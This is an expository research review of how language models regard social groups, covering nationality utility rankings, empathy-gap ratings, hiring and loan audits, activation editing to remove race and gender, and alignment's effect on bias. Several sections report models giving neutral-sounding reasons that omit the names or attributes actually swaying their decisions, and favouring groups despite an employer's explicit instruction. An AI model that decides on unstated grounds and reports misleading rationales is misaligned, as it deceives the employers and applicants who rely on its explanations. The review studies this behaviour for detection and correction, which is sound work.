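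Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fitting on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The utilities for countries predicted 89 to 95 percent of held-out choices. In every model, the three highest-ranked outcomes each saved 60 people from a low- or middle-income country in Africa or Asia. The three lowest each saved one person, most often from Russia or Saudi Arabia. So models still made orderly choices about nationality in 2026. But the number of people saved also had a large effect, and the published examples are rankings, which don't give an exchange rate between lives, such as ten to one.

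### Whether the rankings guide anything else

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models act on these utilities. They told each model that it was in a competition and that, if its work won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, such as saving people from a named country. The models wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures. Three other models then judged pairs of texts without knowing which outcome was at stake.

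If the utilities worked like motives, the texts written for a highly ranked outcome should have won more often, but they didn't. The table leaves out ties, which made up more than half of the comparisons between high and low outcomes.

| Difference between the two prompts | How often the version named first won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea to make an effort or no plea | 76.8% |
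| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The other rows show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. Even when offered the prospect of saving 1,000 lives, the models wrote no better than when offered nothing, which suggests that they don't treat these outcomes as real stakes.

However, a model could write equally good essays for every sponsor and still favour some nationalities when asked whom to help. Mazeika and colleagues found that when the largest models answered questions in free text, such as which painting they would save from a fire, they named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations but had mixed or no effects on their task performance.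 Advice is more relevant than task performance to concerns about unequal treatment.

### Predicting how strongly other people feel

Another way to look for unequal regard is to measure how much emotion a model attributes to people. *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (2025) builds on the finding in psychology that people tend to empathize less with outsiders. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger told a model to adopt an identity, as in "You are a white person". They then gave it someone else's account of an experience, such as a series of job rejections, told it which group that person belonged to, and asked it to rate the intensity of that person's emotion from 0 to 100. The accounts covered 6,050 events.

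Each combination of identities gets an average rating, which is converted to standard deviations from the overall mean. The gap score is the average of these values for matching groups minus the average for different groups. A positive score means the model predicts stronger emotions within a group than between groups.

| Model | Race or ethnicity | Nationality | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.73 | 2.40 | 1.97 |
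| Qwen-2-7B | 1.16 | 1.09 | 1.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.66 | 0.33 | −0.19 |

The scores don't give the size of the gap in rating points. Suppose there are two groups, and a model gives an average rating of 71 when the identities match and 70 when they differ. The overall mean is 70.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the gap score is 2, even though the ratings differ by only one point out of 100. The scores in the table show a consistent pattern, but the differences in ratings may be large or small.

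The pattern was also much weaker in the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B. For religion, this model showed no clear gap when given the simplest instruction to adopt the identity, and the gap reversed with two of the more forceful instructions.

If a model attributed weaker feelings to some people on its own account, that would come close to what Kronfeldner calls denying humanity in the property sense, at least to a slight degree. But here the model is role-playing, and a model that had learned about the human empathy gap could predict that a white person would underestimate a Black person's sadness without having such a gap itself. Comparing the groups' ratings when the model has no assigned identity is more telling. Hou and colleagues included an unspecified "person" for reference, and they report that Llama-3.1-8B gave lower ratings overall to minority groups, which role-play toward outsiders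 doesn't so easily explain.

### Stated values and behaviour in general

Most research that compares models' self-reports with their behaviour isn't about social groups. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet choose directly between values such as privacy, and then choose actions in dilemmas where those values conflicted. The value rankings from the two tasks correlated weakly and negatively (−0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude). Both models ranked privacy 14th when choosing between values and first when choosing actions. Their choices of action were also more consistent across contexts than their stated values were across rewordings. The models chose actions by answering written questions, so the study compares two kinds of answer.

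*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to observing behaviour, because its models played games with payoffs. Each model's partner was another player, not a member of a named group. The study inferred each model's preferences from its answers to questions, then used them to predict what it would do in the final round, when it had no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would take for itself. Errors about the partner's payoff varied with the game and the model.

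Even a study with a category for fairness may not test equal regard. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which compares general principles with choices in specific scenarios, defines preferences about equality and fairness as being willing to give up personal benefit for a more equal outcome. A model could fit this definition and still be more generous to some nationalities than to others. In this section, only the work on exchange rates and on predicted emotions measures how models regard social groups, and the emotion study doesn't ask the models to describe their own attitudes.

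### Whether models can describe their own dispositions

Some evidence suggests that models have information about how they behave, so a wrong self-description may not be due to a lack of it. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as making risky economic choices or writing insecure code. The training data never described the behaviour, but the models could then describe it. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts. The models predicted these properties better than other models trained on the same data, and when the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too.

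Neither study concerns the treatment of groups, and a bias about groups may be harder for a model to report. Betley and colleagues' models learned one behaviour from many consistent examples. A preference between nationalities would more likely come from scattered patterns in pre-training, and alignment training may have rewarded the model for saying it has none. Such training is different from training a model to hide something specific, but it could also make what the model says inconsistent with what it does.

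"I value all people equally" is also hard to check because it can express a principle as well as a prediction, and a person can sincerely hold the principle but fail to live up to it. It would be more informative to ask a model how often it would choose each of two groups in a forced choice, and then run the choice many times. If GPT-4o predicted an even split and then favoured Nigeria, its self-description would be wrong about its behaviour. If it predicted the ranking correctly while still endorsing equality, its prediction would reflect the gap between its principle and its choices.

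## Hiring decisions explained by neutral reasons

Karvonen and Marks had models screen the same résumé under different names and give reasons for their decisions. When the prompts were realistic, the models recommended Black and female candidates for interview more often than white and male ones, by up to 12 percentage points, but the reasons they gave never mentioned race or gender. An employer who sees only sensible reasons may therefore take a biased decision to be fair.

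Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed most such gaps. Karvonen and Marks took 111 IT workers' résumés from one of those studies and made versions that differed only in name, pronouns and email address. They prompted the model to act as a candidate screening agent and decide whether to interview the applicant.

Each prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias. The first was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal. The second stressed that race and gender must not influence the decision and ruled out discrimination either in favour of or against historically disadvantaged groups. The third told the model to double-check its assessment for hidden assumptions. The fourth, several paragraphs long, argued that fairness means eliminating bias, not shifting it.

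### Adding a company and a shortage of places

Karvonen and Marks then made the prompts more realistic. They named a company (Meta, General Motors or Palantir) and pasted in text about its culture from its careers page. In some prompts, they also wrote that the company could interview only ten of more than 200 applicants, so the model should accept only about the top 10 percent.

The table shows the average gap in favour of Black candidates, in percentage points, across the four instructions for each of the four open-weight models. The last column comes from a test that used colleges instead of names.

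| Model | Basic prompt, names | Meta details, names | Meta details, colleges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 7.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 7.6 |

The results vary a lot around the averages. With the Meta details, Mistral's gap was 4.1 points under the second instruction and 14.9 under the third. Some bias also appeared with the basic prompt, where GPT-4o favoured women by 6.8 points under the third instruction.

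GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points with the Meta details when they answered only "Yes" or "No". Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning first brought Gemini's gap close to zero, but adding an instruction to select strictly raised it back to about 7 points. Karvonen and Marks report no measurable bias with reasoning alone, but in their raw figures GPT-4o still favoured Black candidates by about 4 points, and the strict instruction barely changed that gap.

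Differences in acceptance rates may explain part of the effect. With the basic prompt, the four open-weight models accepted 86 to 95 percent of candidates, so few decisions were close enough for a name to change them. The two models with the largest gaps were also the two whose acceptance rates fell furthest when the Meta details were added, to 40 and 54 percent. The realistic prompt may therefore partly expose an existing preference. Acceptance rates can't explain the whole effect, because GPT-4o rejected about a quarter of candidates with the basic prompt but showed a racial gap of only about 1 point.

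### Colleges instead of names

Many employers remove names before screening résumés. To test whether this helps, Karvonen and Marks anonymized the résumés and added a line saying that the applicant was an active member of a college's alumni tech network. The college was Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are white. Each pair has one college in Washington and one in Atlanta, and all four have broadly comparable academic standing.

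Every open-weight model favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse. A college can suggest things other than race, such as prestige, so this alone doesn't show that the models inferred the candidates' race.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to anonymous résumés for jobs in Singapore and asked models to guess each applicant's ethnicity and gender. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.97 for ethnicity with the languages included and 0.13 without them. Removing names therefore does little to hide an applicant's ethnicity if the résumé still lists Tamil or Malay.

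### Opposite decisions with plausible reasons

Karvonen and Marks publish two replies from Claude 4 Sonnet about the same résumé. It describes about 20 years of IT work in the military and a degree in electrical engineering. When the résumé carried the name Tamika Williams, the model recommended an interview. It noted that all the experience was in government and that the résumé could look more polished, but judged the core skills transferable. When the name was Todd Baker, the model listed much the same strengths and the same two concerns, and concluded that he might not be in the top tier.

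Either reply would look reasonable to someone who read it alone. Neither obviously misstates the résumé, since government experience can count for or against an applicant. The replies differ in the weight the model gave to that experience.

To check whether this was typical, the researchers searched the models' reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, in every condition with a statistically significant gap. They found no mention of race or gender as a factor. They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Changing the applicant's name changed the model's decision for 63 résumés, and its reasoning did not acknowledge the applicant's demographics in any of those cases.

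Even a contradictory pair like Tamika and Todd is weak evidence of bias by itself, because any small change to the text might tip a close decision. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example in which minor edits to a prompt change the heroine of a story from Sarah to Anna. Testing for bias requires checking whether the flips tend to favor one group across many pairs.

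An audit of 14 models shows how to count them. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in a typically Black or white name. In 953 pairs it accepted only the white candidate, and in 443 only the Black one. If the names had no effect, these 1,396 flips should have split about evenly. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test, which Karvonen and Marks also use, asks how surprising such an uneven split would be:

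(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 185.6

If the names had no effect, this number would exceed 3.84 only 5 percent of the time, so the names clearly mattered. Yet GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same answer for both candidates in 94 percent of the pairs, and when the answers differed, no single pair shows that the name was the cause. A recruiter who sees each applicant once, under one name, cannot notice the pattern.

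### Unstated reasons in other settings

Researchers had known since 2023 that a chain of thought can leave out what determined an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work, beginning with an experiment by Turpin and colleagues, who always put the correct option in their multiple-choice prompts in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed justifications that never mentioned the position. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent.

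Chen and colleagues later put a suggested answer into the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. Barez and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that such tests can overstate how unfaithful a chain of thought is.

A name on a résumé is also less conspicuous than a planted hint in a prompt, because every résumé has one. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) suggests that less obvious cues are more likely to go unmentioned. It tested 15 open-weight models on prompts that either stated a preference or only implied it. In 28 of 30 comparisons, the models followed an implied preference without saying so more often than a stated one. A name implies race in a similar way, although the study didn't test names.

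Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for unstated reasons. One model reads a few applications and proposes attributes that might affect a decision. Another writes two versions of each application, one with more of the attribute and one with less, and the model under test decides on both. The researchers call an attribute an unverbalized bias if changing it flips decisions significantly more often in one direction than the other, and the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30 percent of the flipped cases. This threshold allows some mentions of the attribute, whereas Karvonen and Marks found none.

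Arcuschin and colleagues ran the search on seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, for hiring, loans and university admissions. For hiring they reused Karvonen and Marks's résumés, so that result isn't fully independent. Every gender bias they counted as unverbalized favoured women, and every racial or ethnic one favoured the minority. The effects in hiring were mostly 3 to 5 points. Arcuschin and colleagues think these effects are smaller than the original gaps because the models reasoned before answering. They also regard the effects as lower bounds, because their statistical tests discard borderline cases.

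One of their loan examples resembles the case of Tamika and Todd. A sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. In one reply, the model called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern, and in the other it said that creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Over 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the replies where the decision changed.

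Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one racial attribute in 67.5 percent of its ordinary replies, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it would note an applicant's background and call it irrelevant. Mentioning race makes a model easier to question, but not necessarily fairer. The method counts calling an attribute irrelevant as a mention, so it can drop that attribute even if it changes Grok's decisions.

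Whether a model's replies state a reason also depends on the task. Gemma 3 12B and 27B favoured loan applicants with good English, but their replies didn't mention it. In hiring, English proficiency had a much larger effect, 21.5 points, but 79 percent of the model's replies cited it. One plausible explanation is that language skills are an acceptable reason to hire someone but a strange reason to lend them money.

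### Moving the activations to a neutral midpoint

Instructions didn't reliably remove the bias, and the models' written reasons didn't reveal it, so Karvonen and Marks tried changing the models' activations. They used affine concept editing, the more careful form of erasure introduced earlier, which sets a projection to a midpoint instead of zero. They applied it to race and gender together, at every layer and token.

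For each layer, they first averaged the activations for texts about each group, giving *r*₊ for one group and *r*₋ for the other. These texts weren't the résumés. They came from a synthetic set of short scenarios that Tamkin and colleagues had written to study discrimination. The researchers then subtracted one average from the other and divided each number in the result by its standard deviation σ, which measures how much that number normally varies:

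*d* = (*r*₊ − *r*₋) / (σ + 0.0001)

The 0.0001 only prevents division by zero. The scaling stops numbers that vary widely for other reasons from dominating the direction, and it reduced the damage to the Gemma-3 models. Dividing *d* by its length gives the direction *u*. The neutral point *b* lies halfway between the two groups' projections:

*b* = ½ (*r*₊ · *u* + *r*₋ · *u*)

Finally, whenever the model computes an activation *v*, the edit moves it along *u* until its projection equals *b*:

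*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*

Suppose activations have only two numbers, with averages of (7, 6) for Black candidates and (1, 2) for white candidates, and standard deviations of 2 and 1. The difference between the averages is (6, 4). Dividing it by the standard deviations gives (3, 4), and dividing that by its length, 5, gives *u* = (0.6, 0.8). The averages project onto *u* at 9.0 and 2.2, so the midpoint *b* is 5.6. An activation at (7, 6) projects 3.4 above *b*, and the edit moves it to (4.96, 3.28). An activation at (1, 2) projects 3.4 below *b*, and the edit moves it to (3.04, 4.72).

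Both activations now have a projection of 5.6, but some of the difference between them remains because, after scaling, *u* doesn't point exactly from one average to the other. A probe could still tell them apart. Another method, LEACE, makes the group averages coincide so that no linear probe can recover the group. Affine editing with a scaled direction doesn't guarantee this, so it is better described as removing one route by which race could affect a decision than as removing all information about race.

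The table shows the results with the Meta details. The gaps are again in favour of Black candidates. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam of academic knowledge.

| Model | Gap after edit, names | Gap after edit, colleges | Change in MMLU score | Candidates accepted, before and after (names) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 79.6%, 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.2 | −2.1 | −3.7 | 53.5%, 67.0% |
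| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.1 | 83.1%, 86.7% |
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.1 | 39.7%, 32.9% |

Karvonen and Marks summarize the remaining bias as typically under 1 percent and always below 2.5 percent, but this is true only of the averages over the four instructions. Under the third instruction, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points after the edit, up from 3.6 points before it.

The loss of general ability was negligible for two models and noticeable for Gemma-3 12B. Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rates also don't fit the paper's claim that the changes in the realistic setting mainly reflect the correction of bias. Before the edit it accepted about 59 percent of Black candidates and 48 percent of white ones, and afterwards it accepted about 67 percent of both, so it became more lenient towards everyone. Mistral's acceptance rate for Black candidates instead fell from about 46 to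 33 percent, while its rate for white candidates hardly moved. The edit closed the gap in both models, but they would give an employer very different shortlists.

### Did the representation of race cause the gap?

Because the edit closed the gap, the gap depended on race or on something else the edit removed. Two features of the experiment point to race. The directions came from short scenarios unrelated to the résumés, so they weren't chosen to equalize these decisions. Directions learned from texts that named or clearly signalled a person's race and gender also shrank the gap between colleges, which makes it much more likely that the models were responding to race and not only to the prestige of Howard or Georgetown.

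The edit may still have removed more than race. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which removing a concept also removed information the model needed for its task. This happens because the directions that represent different features can overlap. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) considers two features whose directions have a cosine similarity of ρ. Removing one leaves the other with √(1 − ρ²) of its original length, which is 80 percent at a similarity of 0.6 and only 44 percent at 0.9. A more elaborate edit can preserve the second feature completely, but at a similarity of 0.9 it must magnify some activations by a factor of at least 2.3.

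In a hiring model, the race direction might overlap with directions for social class or region, or with the expertise direction that Fuentes and Mueller found to affect hiring. Gemma-3 12B's sudden leniency suggests that the edit disturbed something besides race, or that the midpoint wasn't neutral for that model. Edits along random directions would be a useful control. Karvonen and Marks don't claim to have removed everything related to race and gender, and they expect that an edited model may still encode, for example, the stereotype linking nurses with caregiving.

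In an exploratory analysis, the researchers also looked for signs of the bias without editing anything. While models wrote their reasoning, features related to race or gender showed up more readily in the later layers than at the output. This hints that the models process demographic information that they don't express, but the researchers tested few models and warn that they might have picked out patterns by chance.

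A later experiment by Karvonen and colleagues gives another reason for caution about reading activations. They gave a predictor model a transcript and asked it whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour shown. Three tools that describe activations in words or as features didn't improve its predictions for either of the two main models tested. The tools usually picked up both the concept in the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. The experiment covered a range of behaviours and wasn't specifically about hiring.

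### Hidden bias or the result of training?

Karvonen and Marks present the neutral reasons as a natural case of an unfaithful chain of thought. One objection is that the models may be doing roughly what their developers trained them to do. A developer faces far more criticism if its model disadvantages women or Black applicants than if it slightly favours them, so it has little incentive to correct a slight bias in their favour and good reason to avoid a model that mentions it. If so, we would learn little from the experiment about whether models hide behaviour that their developers have tried hard to remove.

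There is some evidence that training produces the lean towards female and Black candidates, but none that any developer wanted it. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, report that alignment training enlarges these candidates' advantages. The audit by Gao and colleagues is consistent with this. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured white and male candidates, while every later model either favoured Black candidates, by up to 3 points, or showed no significant racial gap. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but say they have no direct evidence for it.

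The models might instead be imitating the hiring practices they associate with a particular company. Karvonen and Marks tested a version of this idea by deleting every passage about diversity from Meta's text, and the gaps stayed about the same. The gaps also appeared for a job at Palantir in Texas. These results rule out the wording of Meta's page as the explanation, but not whatever the models had already learned about large American companies.

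Models don't always favour disadvantaged groups. In Singapore, Tan and colleagues found that 18 models tended to favour résumés with details typical of Chinese and Caucasian men. This result is easier to explain if training concentrated on the groups most discussed in the United States, and on obvious signals such as names, than if it taught models to favour disadvantaged groups in general. Asking the models for a short rationale didn't consistently reduce the disparities in that study and sometimes made them worse.

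Whatever the developers intended, the employer's second instruction explicitly forbids favouring historically disadvantaged groups. Under it, Gemini 2.5 Flash still favoured Black candidates by 10.8 points and Gemma-3 12B by 9.9. In the settings where the researchers collected reasons, the employer could not have learned from them that the decisions departed from the instruction. The stated reasons therefore did not match the decisions, even if no human or model meant to conceal anything.

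It is less clear how far this applies to the newest models. Gao and colleagues found no racial or gender gap in GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026. But they asked only for "yes" or "no", with reasoning switched off, and their prompts had no text about company culture and no demand for strict selection. Karvonen and Marks's models had also looked fair under similar conditions. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Arcuschin and colleagues repeated the internal edit, so the evidence that a representation of race drives these decisions still comes from four open-weight models released in 2024 and 2025.

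## Models before and after alignment training

Karvonen and Marks edited models that had already gone through alignment training, so their experiment doesn't show what that training did. The training might have removed some of what the base model represented about race and gender, hidden it, or added something new. Researchers can investigate this when a developer publishes both the base model and the aligned version.

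### Word embeddings after debiasing

Experiments on word embeddings had already shown that a bias can remain after it seems to have disappeared. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured a word's gender bias by its projection onto the direction from "she" to "he", and set this projection to zero for words that shouldn't have a gender, such as "nurse". Zhao and colleagues trained new embeddings that concentrated gender in one number of each vector, which a user could drop. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) tested both methods.

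They took the 500 words with the strongest male bias and the 500 with the strongest female bias before debiasing, and used an algorithm to sort them into two clusters by similarity alone. The clusters matched the original bias of 92.5 percent of the words after the first method and 85.6 percent after the second, compared with almost 100 percent before debiasing. A classifier trained on 1,000 biased words also predicted the original bias of 4,000 others, with 88.9 percent accuracy after the first method and 96.5 percent after the second.

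This happens because removing one direction changes a word's relation to "he" and "she" but hardly changes its relation to most other words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A hiring system trained on biased decisions could therefore still learn to treat these words alike. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but does not determine it.

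Some of this clustering would remain after any reasonable method, because nurses and caregivers do similar work. But alignment training doesn't target a direction at all, so there is even less reason to assume it removes an association.

### "Black" as a race and as a colour

GPT-4 almost always paired "black" with unpleasant words in the word association test, but the result was hard to interpret because "black" can mean a colour or a race. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses this ambiguity to compare base and aligned versions of Llama 3.

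The implicit prompts listed two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and told the model to write "black" after one and "white" after the other. The explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed that black is more related to "grenade" and white to "walkman". An unbiased model would make the stereotyped pairing half the time and almost never agree with the stereotyped statement.

| Llama 3 70B | Base | Aligned |
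|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Makes the stereotyped pairing | 64.1% | 91.4% |

When the prompt told the aligned model to consider black and white only as colours, it made the stereotyped pairing 93.6 percent of the time, about as often as before. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colour words, the figure fell to 38.5 percent, so the model gave the negative word to the white name more often than to the Black one. The model seems to have treated "black" as a colour unless something else in the prompt indicated race.

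Sun and colleagues then looked for this difference in the activations, using two methods. The first was activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. They asked the model whether the word "something" refers to race or color, and replaced the activation for "something" with the one for "black" or "white" from an association prompt. The score is the change in the probability of "color" minus the change in the probability of "race", averaged over layers. If patching raises "color" from 0.40 to 0.55 and lowers "race" from 0.40 to 0.36, the score is 0.15 − (−0.04) = 0.19. A positive score means the model treats the activation more as a color, and a negative score more as a race.

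| Words in the association prompt (Llama 3 8B) | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| "Black" and "white", purely as colours | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| Typically Black and white names | −0.04 | −0.35 |

The second method, SelfIE, inserts an activation into a prompt that asks the model to describe that activation. On the implicit prompts, an average of 96.44 descriptions mentioned race for the base model and 24.75 for the aligned one, a fall the researchers report as 74.4 percent.

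They conclude that alignment makes the model "blind" to race when the context is ambiguous. But the aligned model read names as racial far more strongly than the base model did, so it still had the concept of race. Alignment seems to have made the model distinguish more sharply between contexts that are clearly about race and contexts that might not be.

Both methods also rely on each model to interpret its own activations. A model trained to be careful about race might produce fewer descriptions that mention it, even if its activations carried the same information. This is plausible because such descriptions also fell by 60 percent on the explicit prompts, where race was more obviously at issue. Training a separate probe on each model's activations would avoid this problem.

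### Why representing race less can produce more bias

Sun and colleagues suggest that alignment training teaches a model to avoid stereotypes when it represents race. If the model processes "black" as a colour, it doesn't apply this caution and relies on the word's negative associations in its training text. The base model is less consistent because it hasn't learned this caution and separates the two meanings less clearly.

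*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) provides some independent support for the idea that alignment adds caution without changing much of what the model knows. It compared base and aligned models and found that the direction for truthfulness was very similar in both, while the direction for refusing a request was different.

If the aligned model processes "black" as a colour, its answers are poor evidence of how it treats Black people. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. That standard makes sense for judging how readers will interpret the output, but the results with names suggest that it would poorly predict decisions about individuals.

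To test their explanation, the researchers tried to make Llama 3 8B Instruct represent race more by replacing its activations for "black" and "white" with activations from the prompt "Race: black and white." Stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. The change worked best in the early layers and had little effect after layer 18, which fits the idea that the model determines a word's meaning early.

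They also fine-tuned the model on 431 ambiguous sentences paired with responses about race. Stereotyped pairings fell to 42.4 percent, and agreement with explicit stereotypes fell from 61.1 to 11.5 percent when they changed only the early layers. Changing every layer reduced that agreement to 0.5 percent, but the model then gave no clear answer in 16.8 percent of its responses.

The first intervention is better evidence for the explanation than the fine-tuning, because some of the fine-tuning examples also discussed discrimination and could have taught the model to be wary of stereotypes. The starting figure of 61.1 percent weakens the evidence from both, because the 8B model agreed with most of the stereotypes when asked directly and so had little of the caution that a representation of race is supposed to trigger. The sharp contrast between explicit and implicit answers comes from the 70B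 model, on which the researchers didn't try either intervention.

Karvonen and Marks reduced bias in the hiring experiment by removing information about race, whereas adding it helped in the association test. These results are compatible because the models in the hiring experiment were using race when they shouldn't have, while the model in the association test apparently failed to recognize that race might be relevant. A developer needs to know which problem a model has before choosing a remedy.

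Newer models can also ignore a person while trying to ignore their race. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026), models had to work out which of two urns a coloured chip came from, partly from another participant's report. They also had to state how reliable the participant was, with 0.5 meaning that they ignored the report. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Luna chose exactly 0.5 for 46 percent of participants described as Black and 9 percent of those described as white. When it did use the reports, it rated Black participants as slightly more reliable (0.85 compared with 0.81).

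Telling a Luna model to treat the description as irrelevant made it ignore between 63 and 93 percent of reports from each group. Some other models did not show the same racial gap. GPT-5.6 Terra ignored white participants somewhat more often, and Claude Opus 5 never ignored anyone. Arnold and colleagues attribute the pattern to alignment, but they tested no base models, so they can't show that alignment caused it.

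### Hiring decisions in ten pairs of models

Wang and colleagues compared base and aligned models on a task closer to real use. They tested 20 aligned models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nine base models. For each of 177 occupations, they generated 100 candidate profiles and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of male or female, Black or white, and disabled or not. Each résumé stated these attributes explicitly. Each model then made 70,800 choices between two candidates with different qualifications.

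A regression separated the effect of each attribute from the effect of qualifications. The study reports each result as a log discrimination ratio, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a model's selection rates for two groups with equal qualifications. Zero means no difference. For women, the aligned models had a log ratio of 0.119, meaning they selected women about 13 percent more often than otherwise identical men (e^0.119 = 1.126). In 100 choices between two such candidates, they would choose the woman about 53 times and the man about 47.

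Wang and colleagues compared ten pairs of base and aligned models, each pair sharing an architecture, to isolate the effect of alignment. The last two columns convert the study's ratios into how often a model would choose the candidate over an otherwise identical candidate who is male, white or non-disabled.

| Candidate | Ratio, base | Ratio, aligned | Growth | Chosen, base | Chosen, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
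| Woman | 0.026 | 0.126 | 396% | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| Black | 0.019 | 0.096 | 413% | 50.5% | 52.4% |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 152% | 49.1% | 47.8% |

The growth figures are large partly because the starting values are tiny. The base models' choices were close to random, and qualifications explained almost none of them. Alignment also increased the weight of every qualification, by 235 to 352 percent. An aligned model's choices depend more than a base model's on everything on a résumé, including race, gender and disability.

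Dividing each effect by the effect of a year's work experience corrects for this. On this scale, the advantage for women rose from 3.3 months of experience in the base models to 3.8 months in the aligned ones, and the advantage for Black candidates rose from 2.4 to 2.9 months. The penalty for disabled candidates fell from 4.4 to 2.6 months, even though alignment lowered their chance of being chosen over an otherwise equal candidate.

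Although the chance of winning matters more to an applicant, the comparison with experience is better evidence of whether alignment created the preferences. It suggests that alignment mostly amplified weak tendencies the base models already had.

These tendencies differ from those of human employers. In a review of 169 experiments with fictitious applications, employers gave Black applicants 32 percent fewer positive responses and disabled applicants 41 percent fewer. The aligned models instead favored Black applicants, and they penalized disabled applicants much less than employers did. When a résumé listed no work experience, alignment helped women and Black candidates less than half as much as it otherwise did, and it hurt disabled candidates more than twice as much.

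### Changes by layer and in the training data

Wang and colleagues also examined activations inside Olmo-3-32B, whose developer has published the base model, the aligned model and the training data. They changed one label on the first candidate's résumé, for example from non-disabled to disabled, and recorded the last token's activation with each label. They measured how far the difference between the two activations pointed towards choosing the first candidate. Subtracting the base model's value from the aligned model's gives the shift that alignment produced.

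In early layers, the shift was close to zero for all three attributes. By the final layer, it was +0.440 for being Black, +0.267 for being a woman and −0.083 for being disabled. Averaged over all layers, the shift for disability was also slightly positive (+0.049), so the negative effect appears only in later layers. Disability again had the least favourable average in Olmo-3-7B and Qwen 2.5-72B.

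This method measures how strongly a label pushes the model towards an answer, not how clearly the model represents the label. An early layer could encode that a candidate is Black before the model forms a preference for "1" or "2". The results therefore show that race has more influence on the aligned model's choice, but not that the model's representation of race is stronger or new. The researchers didn't erase any representations to see whether the choices changed.

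The researchers suspect that disability fares worst because it appears less often in the alignment data. Of the 110,295 safety conversations in Olmo 3's data, 4.6 percent mention disability, 5.8 percent mention gender, and 5.1 percent mention race. The gap is wider among conversations containing advocacy for a group's equal standing, where disability appears 34 percent less often than gender and 40 percent less often than race. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require training a model on more balanced data.

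Most of the change may happen early in alignment training. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) tested one Olmo model at four points in training and found that its age bias in hiring grew during supervised fine-tuning and hardly changed in the later stages. Supervised fine-tuning also increased the model's response to qualifications more than any other stage did, as one would expect if both effects came from the résumé having more influence on the model's decisions.

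### Denying consciousness and attributing minds to others

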